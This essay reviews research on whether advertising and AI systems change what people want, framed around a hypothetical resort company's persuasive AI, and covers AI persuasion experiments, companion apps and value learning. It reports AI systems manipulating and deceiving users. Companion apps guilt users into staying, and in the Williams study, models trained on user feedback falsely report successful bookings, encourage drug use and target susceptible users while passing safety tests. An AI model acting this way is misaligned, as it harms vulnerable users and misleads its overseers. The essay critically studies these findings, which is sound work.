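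More than 80 per cent of the brands lost money on a typical week's advertising. Galbraith took companies' spending on advertising as a sign of its power, and American companies spent $256 billion on it in 2019. But Shapiro and colleagues suggest that managers may overestimate its effects, or may fear for their jobs if they reveal that a campaign lost money. Hayek's claim that no single producer can determine what people want seems fairly plausible on this evidence, at least for groceries.

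The advertised guest's case differs in important ways. The main calculation assumes that an advertisement's effect shrinks by a tenth each week and ends after a year. If advertising had given a whole region a taste for something over decades, the calculation would treat this as an ordinary regional difference and remove it. Shoppers also know what they think of a familiar brand of soup, whereas few people have a settled opinion about living in a resort. Galbraith's main worry was that all advertising taken together makes people want more things, which the sales of one brand at a time can't confirm or rule out.

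### Habits that people would rather break

Companies can also keep customers by making a product hard to stop using. In *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song define addiction as a combination of habit and weak self-control. A product is habit-forming if using it today makes a person want it more tomorrow. A person has a self-control problem if she uses more of it today than she would have chosen in advance.

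In 2020, about 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. To measure habit, the researchers offered a randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. This group used the apps for 56 minutes a day less than the comparison group, a drop of 39 per cent. After the payments ended, they still used them for 19 minutes a day less over the next three weeks, and 12 minutes less over the three weeks after that. The lasting reduction shows that a habit can weaken as well as form.

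To measure self-control, the researchers let another randomly chosen group set daily limits that they usually couldn't override on the spot. The limits were optional, but 78 per cent set limits that cut them off and kept them into the final weeks. Their use fell by 22 minutes a day over twelve weeks. On average, participants would have given up $4.20 to have the tool for three weeks. People usually pay to restrict themselves only when they expect to do something they would rather not do.

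Allcott and colleagues estimate that without self-control problems, people would use the apps 31 per cent less, or 48 minutes a day, which is more than twice the reduction they observed when people set limits. The difference comes from a model in which each day's overuse strengthens the next day's habit, so the estimate depends on assumptions about how habits build up and fade. The experiment took place early in the pandemic, with participants who had answered advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. When the researchers adjusted the sample to better match the American population, the estimate went up.

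The average also hides large differences between people. In *Digital addiction* (2026), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song report that self-control problems added less than ten minutes a day for 22 per cent of participants and more than a hundred for 13 per cent. About 42 per cent didn't want to change how much they used their phones. Among those who received payments, cutting back improved concentration but had no clear effect on happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression. The apps have changed since 2020, particularly with the spread of short videos, so the figures may differ now.

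The 2026 paper puts the harm from overuse at about $20 billion a year across the United States. By comparison, it cites estimates that a single platform is worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to its American users. People can therefore overuse something and still be better off with it. (Such estimates can exaggerate the benefit if people use a platform partly because everyone else does, as some students did with TikTok.)

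These experiments measured what people did, and many participants already wanted to do less of it. The apps had changed their habits without persuading them that scrolling was a good way to spend an evening. Full attendance at the resort's nightly parties would be similarly weak evidence that residents wanted to spend their lives that way.

### Changing political opinions by conversation

Unlike a television advertisement, a chatbot can answer a person's objections. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments on persuasion by chatbots, with 76,977 British adults and 19 language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. In each conversation, a model argued for a position that the researchers had given it on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0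 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average.

Conversations with one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people's average agreement by nearly 12 points, compared with people who had no such conversation. Conversations with two of the models were also more persuasive than 200-word messages written by the same models, by 41 and 52 per cent.

The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Models instructed to concentrate on facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models instructed only to be as persuasive as they could. Storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values did less well. Giving a model details about the participant, such as their politics and the reasons for their opinion, added only about 0.4 points. But the participants were discussing public policy with an unfamiliar model for a few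 minutes. Knowing that someone is lonely may help much more when the question is whether they should move to a place full of company.

About 81 per cent of the models' claims were accurate, but changes that made a model more persuasive often made it less accurate. When a newer version of GPT-4o concentrated on information, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. This may be because a model that has to produce 25 claims in a short conversation starts to run out of accurate ones. The false claims don't seem to explain why the models were persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive.

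Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a model to predict which reply would most change a person's opinion, and used it to choose among at least a dozen possible replies at every turn. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, roughly the level of a much larger commercial one. A resort company could afford to do the same. The most persuasive combination of methods had an estimated effect of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who disagreed at the start, and nearly 30 per cent of the claims it produced were inaccurate.

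A month after participants talked to GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect remained. They had also agreed to take part in a paid survey, and few people may want to spend nine minutes arguing about housing policy with a chatbot outside that setting.

More recent AI systems are probably better persuaders than early ones, which were on average no more persuasive than people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports a contest among AI, ordinary people, the best performers in a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, including four world champions. The AI was more persuasive than the experts.

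A person who learns something true and changes her mind is usually better off. Experiments by Lin and colleagues, published in 2025, found that AI persuaded voters in the United States, Canada and Poland by giving them relevant facts and evidence. But the models argued for whichever side they were assigned, so their facts were one-sided, like those the resort's system chose for the persuaded guest.

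### Steering purchases and personal decisions

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sabour, Liu and colleagues gave 233 people advice from an AI agent based on GPT-4o. Some participants helped an imaginary customer choose a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medicine or an online clothes shop. One option suited the customer's needs and budget, and the others were bad in different ways. For example, one was cheap to buy but required a subscription that would eventually cost more than the customer could afford. Other participants considered a personal problem, such as a quarrel with a close friend, where the bad options included withdrawing and blaming oneself.

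Participants rated the options, talked to an agent for at least ten turns and then rated them again. A neutral agent tried to help. A second agent secretly aimed to steer people towards one of the bad options. A third had the same aim and a list of psychological tactics, including guilt trips and false deadlines.

In the shopping tasks, people switched to a harmful option in 61 per cent of cases after talking to the agent with a secret goal, compared with 28 per cent after talking to the neutral one. For the personal problems, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. The list of tactics made almost no difference. Most people found the agents helpful, including 87 per cent of those who got shopping advice from the agent with a secret goal. Only 13 per cent of that group mentioned any sign that it was trying to influence them.

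Everyone made their choices with an agent, so these figures compare good advice with bad advice. The neutral agent led people to switch to the *best* option in 32 per cent of shopping cases and 28 per cent of personal ones, so part of the gap reflects how much honest AI advice can help. The choices were also imaginary, concerned somebody else's needs and involved products without brand names. Choices like these will be easier for an adviser to change than ones a person has cared about for years. Sabour and colleagues took their measurements straight after the conversation, so they couldn't tell how long the changes lasted.

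In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) ran larger experiments at Google DeepMind that involved some real money. Their 10,101 participants lived in Britain, the United States and India. Some divided an imaginary sum between a safe investment fund and a risky one, some considered a public policy, and some chose between two food supplements. The researchers had invented the funds and supplements.

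A third of the participants read cards that favoured one side. Another third talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of promoting one side and instructions not to deceive anyone. The remaining third talked to the model when it had instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. The first three rows of the table cover only people who initially leaned towards the other side.

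| | One-sided cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI told to use manipulative tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the other fund | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Switched sides on a policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Switched to the other supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Invested bonus money in their chosen strategy | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Signed a petition about the policy | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Gave bonus money to a campaign group | 12% | 15% | 15% |
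| Gave up bonus money to try a supplement | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Either the cards alone had a sizeable effect or many people had no firm opinion to begin with. Some would probably have crossed the midpoint of the scale just because the researchers asked them twice. The AI did much better than the cards on investments, but on supplements it did better only when it was instructed to manipulate people. Participants complained that its health advice was dull and repetitive, perhaps because of the model's safety training, and this may explain the weaker result on supplements.

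People's actions changed less than their opinions. The AI increased the proportion who risked their bonus on an investment by eight to ten percentage points. The differences in donations and in spending on supplements were small enough to be due to chance. This is a reason for caution about the other experiments, where people could change their answers without giving anything up.

In the policy conversations, instructing the AI to manipulate raised the share of its replies that contained a manipulative tactic from 9 to 30 per cent, but people changed their minds about as often as they did without that instruction. Appeals to guilt and fear were associated with less persuasion, while blaming an outside group and casting doubt on other sources were associated with more. Akbulut and colleagues found only correlations, and a model may have used guilt when it was already failing to persuade. Both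 they and Sabour's team found that a model with a hidden goal often didn't need a list of manipulative tactics to sway people. Anyone judging how far a choice was steered should consider the adviser's goal as well as its tactics.

The investment results let us estimate how much a person's final choice reveals about what she wanted beforehand. Suppose half of all investors lean towards the risky fund, and an AI system promotes it. If everyone who already favours the fund sticks with it and 65 per cent of the others switch, there will be 65 converts for every 100 original supporters. Only about 61 per cent of those who end up favouring the fund would have leaned towards it before the conversation. With the one-sided cards, the figure would be 74 per cent. An observer who sees only the final choice therefore loses a good deal of information about what people originally wanted, even though the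 AI failed to convert about a third of those it tried to persuade.

### Companion apps that discourage people from leaving

Some AI systems talk to the same person for months. Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai offer users a friend or romantic partner, and most of these apps earn more when people stay longer. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested how these apps respond when a user says goodbye. For each of six apps, they ran 200 trials in which a language model played the user, chatted briefly and then said it was leaving.

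On five of the apps, 37 per cent of the replies used emotional manipulation, ranging from 14 per cent on Chai to 59 per cent on PolyBuzz. In some replies, the companion complained that the user was leaving too soon. In others, it hinted at a secret or described grabbing the user's arm. The sixth app, Flourish, which a public benefit corporation runs to improve people's well-being, never used emotional manipulation.

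To test whether the messages worked, the researchers asked 1,161 American adults to talk to a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. After an ordinary farewell, people stayed an average of 16 seconds. When the companion said it had one more thing to tell them, they stayed 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages instead of 0.2. The other manipulative replies kept them for 42 to 63 seconds.

People stayed out of curiosity when the companion hinted at a secret, and anger explained some of the extra messages. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued, three quarters of the participants repeated that they wanted to leave, and many were just being polite. One person reassured the companion that it had "been more than enough". A company would therefore be wrong to treat the extra time as a sign of satisfaction.

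The experiment measured a delay of about a minute on one occasion. In a further experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that the same tactics made people more inclined to stop using an app and criticise it to others. Companion apps already lose many users over time. Earlier research by De Freitas and others found that talking to an AI companion can relieve loneliness, so someone who keeps coming back may have a good reason.

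### When people let a chatbot judge for them

An AI system can weaken a person's independent judgment even if no company wants it to. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations between members of the public and Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. They looked for what they call disempowerment, including cases where a conversation could distort a user's beliefs or replace the user's judgment with the chatbot's.

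In some of the disturbing examples they found, the chatbot enthusiastically agreed with users who believed that others were persecuting them, or who had grandiose ideas about themselves. It also passed firm moral judgment on people it had heard about from only one side, and wrote entire personal messages involving value judgments, which users appeared to send word for word. If a woman sends her partner a break-up message written this way, sending it is her own act, but she may not have formed the opinion of him that it expresses.

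Sharma and colleagues found severe disempowerment in fewer than one in a thousand AI conversations. It was considerably more common when people discussed relationships or how to live, the subjects closest to choosing a world. On a service with ten million conversations a day, a rate of one in a thousand would mean 10,000 severe cases daily. They also found that disempowering conversations had become more common over time, and that users rated them more highly than others.

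The study measured the *potential* for harm, because a transcript rarely shows what happened afterwards. Some users may have ignored the advice or talked to a friend the next morning. The high ratings are weak evidence that the conversations helped users judge well, since a person may be pleased with a conversation precisely because it confirmed what she already suspected.

### Whether anyone came to want a different life

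None of these researchers asked people, before and after, whether they wanted a different career, faith or community. The experiments therefore provide no evidence for or against the idea that advertising or AI lastingly changes the kind of life people want. The longest follow-up on opinions was a month, and the phone experiment lasted a few months.

Extending the short-term results to longer periods is risky. Suppose one conversation moves someone's opinion by 10 points, and 40 per cent of any change survives each month. If he has one conversation a month, the total effect levels off at about 17 points, since 10 ÷ (1 − 0.4) is 16.7. If he has one every day, the same calculation gives more than 300 points on a scale that stops at 100. Repeated conversations must therefore have a diminishing effect at some point, but the single-conversation experiments can't show whether this starts after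 two conversations or two hundred.

People's deeper wishes may be harder to change. Sabour's participants gave in less often on personal problems than on shopping, perhaps because they trusted their own intuitions more. A person's wish to live near her sister also rests on years of experience and is reinforced by her sister's continuing phone calls, and an AI system has no comparable influence in a nine-minute conversation.

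On the other hand, emigrants' values do change after years of living among other people, and a companion app could have a similar effect on a user who talks to it every evening and sees hardly anyone else. To find out, researchers would need to follow such users for years, along with similar people who don't use one, and ask both groups about their plans and values. A fair comparison would be difficult because lonely people are probably more likely to start using a companion app.

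### What the evidence means for the resort

The evidence on television shows that most advertising sells very little, so the family of the guest who saw the advertisements has a reason not to exaggerate their effect. Thousands of people presumably saw the same advertisements and stayed at home, and she may have wanted an easy life for reasons of her own. Her inability to picture a good life anywhere else is still worth taking seriously, but her family can't assume that the company caused it.

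The persuaded guest talked for weeks with a system trained to enrol people, which is more exposure than anyone had in these experiments. The experiments make it quite believable that the system improved his opinion of the resort and tipped a decision he was unsure about. They offer much less support for the idea that it gave him new values. A lonely man who moves somewhere sociable may be acting on a wish he has had for years, but be mistaken about how well the resort would satisfy it.

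This is encouraging for his family, because a mistaken idea is easier to correct than a new set of values. A month away from the website should help if his enthusiasm fades as the effect on political opinions did. But more than a third of that effect remained after a month, so a longer break would be a better test.

But even short-lived influence can do lasting damage. The company only needs the guest to be persuaded on the day he signs. By the time his enthusiasm fades, he may have spent his savings and given up his job and his flat. If he then gets used to the resort and comes to like it, that will be the effect of living there, which no experiment on chatbots has measured.

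## Learning people's values when their choices can be steered

Suppose the resort company uses its records of everyone who signed up, including the persuaded guest, to train a second AI system that recommends places to live. This is an example of value learning, which means building systems that infer what people want from their behaviour, words or ratings. The new system would treat the guest's signature as a sign that lonely men want to live at the resort, even though the company's first system had talked him into it.

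The problem gets worse when the system that learns from people's choices can also influence them. If its score depends on whether people approve of what it offers, it can raise the score by offering something better or by making people easier to please. The score doesn't distinguish between the two, and the second is sometimes easier.

### Worlds designed to win approval

Armstrong (2014), in *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*, imagines a superintelligent AI that designs future societies for people to inspect. If they approve of one, it comes into existence. The AI is secretly evil, but its programming forces it to carry out every step honestly, so it can do harm only through the worlds it chooses to present. It therefore designs a siren world, which looks irresistible but hides terrible features. Armstrong describes one that he thinks would fool him. This world seems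 strange and a little frightening at first, but the longer he studies it, the more he seems to learn about his own values. Its suffering is hidden in details too complicated for any human to follow.

Armstrong then drops the assumption of an evil designer. If siren worlds are possible, a search through every possible world for the one inspectors like best could find one by accident. The search could also find what he calls a marketing world, which contains no deliberately hidden evil but is as good as it can be at winning approval. It may be terrible in every other respect. People in a truly good society don't spend their days assuring imaginary observers that they are happy, so inspectors could easily prefer a world where people do.

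In a simple invented example, a world has ten units of resources to divide between quality, *q*, which makes life there good, and display, *s*, which only impresses inspectors. A unit of display impresses them twice as much as a unit of quality, so their approval is *q* + 2*s*. Since *q* + *s* = 10, approval equals 20 − *q*, and the inspectors most approve of a world with no quality.

Now suppose the inspectors choose at random among the worlds with an approval score of at least 12. If resources come in whole units, *q* can be anything from 0 to 8, and its average is 4. If they require a score of at least 18, *q* can only be 0, 1 or 2, and its average falls to 1, so the higher standard gives them a worse world on average.

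Armstrong connects this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. He proposes searching less hard. The inspectors could choose at random among acceptable worlds, or take the first acceptable one they find. They could also consider only the worlds that would result from, say, 25 important yes-or-no decisions. That gives 2²⁵ worlds, or about 33.6 million, which he thinks is probably too few to include a marketing world. But inspectors who look at very few worlds probably won't find a good one either.

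### Objections to searching less hard

One commenter on the post doubted that marketing worlds would arise without a malicious designer, because good features tend to occur together. A society with few abortions will probably also have little poverty and few unwanted pregnancies. An engineer who wants a fast and efficient car will get an aerodynamic one without asking for it.

Armstrong replied that someone who asked only for as few abortions as possible might get a world with no conceptions, or with no people. The society with the highest score on one measure need not do well on the rest, even though societies that do well in one way often do well in others. He also pointed out that a marketing world is optimised for persuading inspectors, so it will have the appearance of liberty rather than real liberty wherever the two conflict.

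The disagreement is partly about how much people can fake. Suppose display in the example can never exceed quality, because inspectors would notice. The most popular world then has five units of display and five of quality. It is still the worst of the worlds that use all their resources and pass this check, but it is much better than a world with no quality.

Another commenter objected that Armstrong hadn't shown that a lower standard helps. The commenter argued that if approval is the best available estimate of quality, the world with the most approval is still the best bet, even if a better one exists. Armstrong answered that getting the last bit of approval usually takes resources away from other things, just as the world with the most bananas probably has no apples.

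This answer follows from the example's assumption that every world uses all ten units. If some resources can go to waste, approval also helps inspectors avoid wasteful worlds. The table compares the two assumptions, with every possible division into whole units equally likely.

| Minimum approval | Average quality when worlds use all ten units | Average quality when worlds may waste some |
|---|---|---|
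| None | 5.0 | 3.3 |
| 7 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| 12 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| 18 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

When waste is possible, a modest standard is better than none and a very high one is worse than either, so the commenter is right that a lower standard doesn't always help. But approval can be a good guide to ordinary worlds and still be misleading about the few that score highest out of billions, because those few may score so highly because of the inspectors' mistakes.

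Limiting the search to a few decisions has a weakness too. One of the 25 decisions might be whether to invest in a small company that will later build a powerful AI with aims of its own. That AI would have a reason to make its world look attractive to inspectors, since it would exist only if they chose that world. Armstrong allowed for this by assuming that none of the decisions would create an AI that optimises for approval, but inspectors might not be able to tell which decisions would.

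Armstrong later moved away from the idea that people should avoid optimising. When a reader asked whether he now thought it better to model everything people know about their preferences and their uncertainty, including that each extra amount of a good thing usually matters less, he largely agreed, but thought some pressure against optimising might still be useful.

The example shows why diminishing returns help. If approval is √*q* + 2√*s*, the first unit of quality counts for much more than the tenth, and the most popular world has two units of quality and eight of display. That is better than a world with no quality, but it is still mostly display because the inspectors give display too much weight. Better modelling can't remove an error that nobody knows about, so Armstrong had a reason to keep some of his original caution.

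### When a system can change the wishes it learns

The inspectors in this example keep the same standard throughout. A system that talks to people for weeks can change their standard as well.

Many value-learning methods assume that people choose better options more often than worse ones, but sometimes make mistakes. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) describe the most common version, Boltzmann rationality, in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. In this model, the probability that someone chooses an option is proportional to exp(β*U*), where *U* is how much the person values the option and β is how reliably they choose what they value. If β is zero, they choose at random. As β increases, they become more likely to choose the best option.

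Suppose β is 1 and people split evenly between the resort and staying at home. The system infers that they value the two equally. If a sales campaign then raises enrolment to 90 per cent, the odds of choosing the resort become nine to one, and the system infers that people value the resort ln 9, or about 2.2, units more than staying at home. It would infer the same thing if the company had achieved that rise by improving the food.

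AI alignment is the attempt to make AI systems act on people's preferences or values. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) argue that most alignment methods wrongly treat preferences as fixed. In their opening example, Alice has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. The assistant can't satisfy both requests. If its training rewards it for her future satisfaction, it may earn the most reward by soothing her worries about her health until she is happy to eat badly.

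To study such cases, Carroll and colleagues extend a standard mathematical model called a Markov decision process. In the standard model, a system takes a series of actions that change the world around it, and one fixed function scores each step. The system chooses its actions to maximize the expected total score. The extended model adds the person's state of mind, which includes wishes, beliefs and emotions. Each state of mind has its own scoring function, and the system's actions can change the person's state of mind. The same step can therefore have several scores, and the system's designer has to decide which one to use.

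In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. At first, Bob rates being left alone at 10 and being shown a conspiracy theory at −100. But seeing one turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates seeing more at 100. Suppose the system adds up the ratings Bob gives at each moment. Over two rounds, the total is 20 for leaving him alone and 0 for showing him conspiracy theories. Over three rounds, the totals are 30 and 100. A system that plans at least three rounds ahead will therefore convert him, although by his original ratings those three rounds would total −300.

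Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two possible sets of wishes and an irreversible change from one to the other. If the person's long-run average score would be higher after the change than it could ever be without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will cause the change. It will do so however strongly the person objects beforehand, because the objection lowers the score only temporarily, while the gain continues indefinitely.

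To conclude from these numbers that Bob is better off converted, we must assume that he scores things on the same scale before and after his conversion, and that he doesn't exaggerate either time. The first assumption is open to the same doubt as Pettigrew's calculation for the emigrant. As for the second, the original Bob could prevent his conversion by giving it −1,000, but the converted Bob could answer with scores of 2,000, and neither would have a reason to stop exaggerating.

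### Eight ways to score changing wishes

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing which wishes count. The table gives them in plain words.

| How the system scores what happens | Main problem |
|---|---|
| By the wishes the person has at each moment | It can pay to give people wishes that are easier to satisfy |
| By the wishes the person has at the end | Objections at the start count for nothing |
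| By the wishes the person had at the start | The system may hold people to wishes they would have outgrown |
| By the wishes the person would have had without the system | The system can't help people improve on those wishes, and may still influence them badly |
| By the wishes at each moment, with a ban on changing how they develop | The system may be able to do almost nothing |
| By the next moment only | Some harmful influence pays off at once |
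| By one set of wishes that the designers consider correct | The designers have to pick the right set |
| Only by actions that every possible set of wishes rates at least as highly as doing nothing | Doing nothing may be the only such action |

Current practice resembles some of the riskier options. Systems that recommend videos or articles usually count clicks, which reflect what a user wants at the time, so they roughly follow the first row. Developers commonly train chatbots by asking people to compare finished answers and rewarding the kind they prefer. This is closer to the second row, since people judge an answer after it has affected them. They can then prefer an answer because it flatters them or because its errors are hidden.

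Scoring by a person's original wishes doesn't always remove the reason to change them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. If he became one, he would hate it. A system that scores everything by his original wishes will encourage him to write, and will continue even after his wishes have changed as a result and he is miserable. Asking people again from time to time may not help either, because once Bob is a conspiracy theorist, he will ask for more conspiracy theories every time the system checks.

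Another possible remedy is to limit how far ahead the system plans. A system that plans only one step ahead can't carry out a manipulation that takes ten steps, and it won't annoy a user now for a reward next week. But a misleading headline gets a click immediately and reduces the reader's trust in the site later, so a system has to plan further ahead to take that loss into account. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer planning partly to avoid such clickbait. The best planning distance therefore depends on which kind of influence is more likely in a particular setting.

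The last row of the table describes the most protective rule, which Carroll and colleagues devised themselves. Suppose a woman's present life scores 10 by her present wishes and 2 by the wishes she would have if the system influenced her. The rule would let the system help her move to a seaside village that scores 11 by the first set and 5 by the second, since the village scores higher than her present life by both. But it forbids anything that scores lower than inaction by either set, which in Bob's case rules out everything except leaving him alone.

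Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight notions either tend to lead to unwanted influence or are too cautious to be practical. Their examples are simple and invented, so they prove that each notion can fail, but not how often it would. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the system already knows exactly how people's wishes would change. This makes the result more troubling, because even perfect knowledge of people's wishes wouldn't determine which wishes to serve. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage without a general theory of which wishes count when they help friends who change their minds, and AI systems might learn to make similarly acceptable compromises.

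### Manipulation and education with the same scores

Suppose a woman lives an active life in a city. She scores that life at 10 and life at the resort at 3. An AI system could influence her so that she scores the active life at 2 and the resort at 12, and then moves to the resort.

| | The life she has now | The life she would move to |
|---|---|---|
| By her present wishes | 10 | 3 |
| By the wishes she would have afterwards | 2 | 12 |

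If the system scores each outcome by the wishes she would have in it, influencing her scores 12 and leaving her alone scores 10, so it should influence her. If it scores both outcomes by her present wishes, influencing her scores only 3, so it should leave her alone. Many people would prefer the second result, particularly if the system influenced her by exploiting her loneliness.

Now suppose the woman grew up at the resort, and the influence is an education that would lead her to an active life in the city. She scores the resort at 10 and the city at 3. After the education, she would score them at 2 and 12. The table and the verdicts are the same as before. If the system counts the wishes she would have in each outcome, it should educate her. If it counts her present wishes, it should leave her uneducated, and many people who wanted to protect the woman in the city would now object.

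No rule that uses only the scores can allow the education and forbid the manipulation. The rule that requires every set of wishes to agree forbids both, since the move scores worse by her present wishes in each case. Carroll and colleagues make the same point with a version of Bob's story in which Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge, but once she has exercised she is glad of it and wants more. Her numbers are identical to Bob's, yet many people who would protect Bob from the conspiracy theories would let the trainer nudge Diana.

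One reply is that manipulation differs from good teaching in its methods rather than in the resulting scores, and the model leaves those methods out. A designer could add information about them, along with people's wishes about how their own wishes should change. Carroll and colleagues agree that the problem comes partly from missing information, but doubt that anyone could include everything relevant in practice. Someone would also have to decide which kinds of change are acceptable, a question that philosophers who judge a wish by its history have tried to answer.

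*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) takes up this question by distinguishing legitimate changes in people's moral preferences, which an AI system should follow, from illegitimate ones, which it might ignore. If someone's later answers reflect more thought about the same information, a system could give them more weight. If the answers vary at random, it could use methods that tolerate noise. This is sensible for someone answering a series of questions, but it doesn't settle what to do about the native. After leaving the resort, she may have thought longer about her life, but she may have done so among people who despise the resort.

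*Constructive Alignment* (2026) concludes more generally that if alignment means only satisfying the preferences people express, it can't distinguish a system that respects their agency from one that gets its way by shaping what they want. The woman's story supports this, because she speaks equally favourably afterwards in both versions.

### Training on users' approval

The examples about Bob and Diana show that a system could gain by influencing people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training methods would produce such behaviour. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated its replies, much as real people do with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Over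 several rounds of this, the researchers trained the model to produce more of what got good ratings and less of what got bad ones.

The experiments covered four kinds of conversation. In the first, users asked for therapy-like support with problems such as drug use. In the second, they asked the model to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool failed and they couldn't see the error. In the third, they wanted advice about whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. In the fourth, they asked political questions.

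Harmful behaviour appeared in all four settings within a few rounds of training. The booking assistant told users that their booking had succeeded, or tried to discourage them from travelling. In the therapy conversations, the model encouraged people who wanted to take drugs or commit violence. When users were unsure about a risky activity, the model left out the drawbacks, and many more of them went ahead. Larger models from another family, Gemma 2, also became more harmful after the same training.

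At first, every simulated user rewarded this kind of behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy, so Williams and colleagues then made only some users susceptible. Even when just 2 per cent were susceptible, the trained model gave those users harmful encouragement and treated almost everyone else appropriately. The descriptions of susceptible users hinted that they were gullible or depended heavily on the chatbot, but the result didn't require hints that obvious.

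A model can gain by targeting susceptible users even if they make up only 2 per cent of the total. Suppose that out of 100 users, 98 approve of honest advice and dislike flattery, while two do the reverse. A model that is honest with everyone gets 98 approvals, and one that flatters everyone gets two. A model that can tell the users apart and flatters only the two who like it gets all 100. The gain shrinks as the susceptible group gets smaller, but some gain remains as long as the model can recognise them.

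Training a system to get signatures could lead it to exploit people's loneliness, as the resort company's system exploited the persuaded guest's. An inspector who is not lonely could try the website for an afternoon and find nothing wrong.

#### Attempts to prevent it

Williams and colleagues tried two ways of preventing the harmful behaviour. Mixing in examples of safe behaviour throughout training did little to prevent harm in the therapy conversations, even when these examples made up as much as three quarters of the training data. Having another language model remove harmful conversations before training often helped. In the booking conversations, however, it led the assistant to stop lying about successful bookings and instead steer users away from booking, which was harder to detect.

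The trained models often scored about the same as before on standard tests for flattery and offensive language, and there was no difference when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible. Adding safe examples improved the scores without preventing the harm, so a developer who relied on the tests might think the problem was solved.

The researchers also had one model write out its reasoning before it replied. In that reasoning, the model nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, and quite often endorsed deceiving people for their own benefit. A manipulative friend or a paternalistic official might make the same excuse, but the written reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Training had rewarded the advice, and the model may have learned to produce the justification as a by-product.

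#### How far the result applies to real users

The researchers used simulated users rather than real people, chose settings where they expected harmful responses, and made the simulated users reward them. They describe their setup for advice about harmful activities as unrealistic, because users always enjoyed the activity and rated the rest of the conversation more highly afterwards. The models were small by the standards of 2026. The experiments therefore show that training on users' approval can produce targeted manipulation when some users reward it, but not how often this happens in commercial products.

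There is some reason to think real users would sometimes reward it. People like agreement, and they often rate a conversation before they can know how the advice turned out. A user who can't see that a booking failed will be pleased to hear that it worked. Williams and colleagues also cite a study in which training on paid raters' judgments led models to mislead real people about whether answers were correct.

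Paid raters are harder to target than users because a model usually has no information about the person who will rate its answer. It can exploit only the mistakes that raters have in common. A company that trains its system on ratings from its own customers loses this protection. The more information the system has about each customer, the more precisely it can adapt to that customer's weaknesses.

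### Following agreed norms instead of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that researchers should stop treating preferences as the target of alignment. Their argument can be set out as follows:

1. People's preferences come from their values and reasons, so they are evidence of what matters to people.
2. Preferences change, and sometimes neither the old ones nor the new ones are better informed.
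3. An instruction to satisfy someone's preferences then leaves open which preferences to satisfy.
4. A role such as assistant, teacher or driver has standards that still apply when a person's preferences change.
5. So an AI system should follow the standards that suit its role, and use people's preferences as information about how to do so.

The second step matters most. If Alice wants fast food because she has misread a medical report, an assistant could aim for what she would want if she were better informed, which is one kind of idealised preference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this as a partial solution. This approach doesn't help if Alice knows all the facts and has come to care less about living a long time.

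They suggest that AI assistants should generally be held to the standard people expect of a good assistant. Such an assistant doesn't assume it knows what someone wants. When a choice is hard, it helps the person understand the options and doesn't pretend to know which is best. It pays attention to the values behind a request, and lets those values change without manipulating the person. It also refuses to harm others. In Alice's case, a good assistant might remind her of her earlier instruction, ask whether she has changed her mind, and order the food if she says yes. It can do this without deciding whether the earlier or the later Alice has the better wishes.

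This is closer to current practice than it sounds. Developers often ask raters whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless, which is different from asking whether they would enjoy it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that such training already teaches systems to meet standards, although researchers usually describe it as satisfying preferences.

Their proposal also handles the woman in the city and the woman at the resort better than any rule about scores. An agreed standard could allow an AI tutor to teach openly and forbid a sales system from exploiting loneliness. These rules depend on how the system behaves, not on how highly the pupil or the customer would score her life afterwards. Observers can often check how a system behaves even when they disagree about which life is better.

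#### Tasks that are easier to satisfy

A system that tries to do each task well can still have an incentive to influence what people ask for. Suppose an assistant scores 5 on average when it helps a lonely man look for friends near home, and 9 when it helps him book a place at the resort. If it adds up its scores over many tasks, it gains by getting him to ask for the booking, and it could do this while performing every task well.

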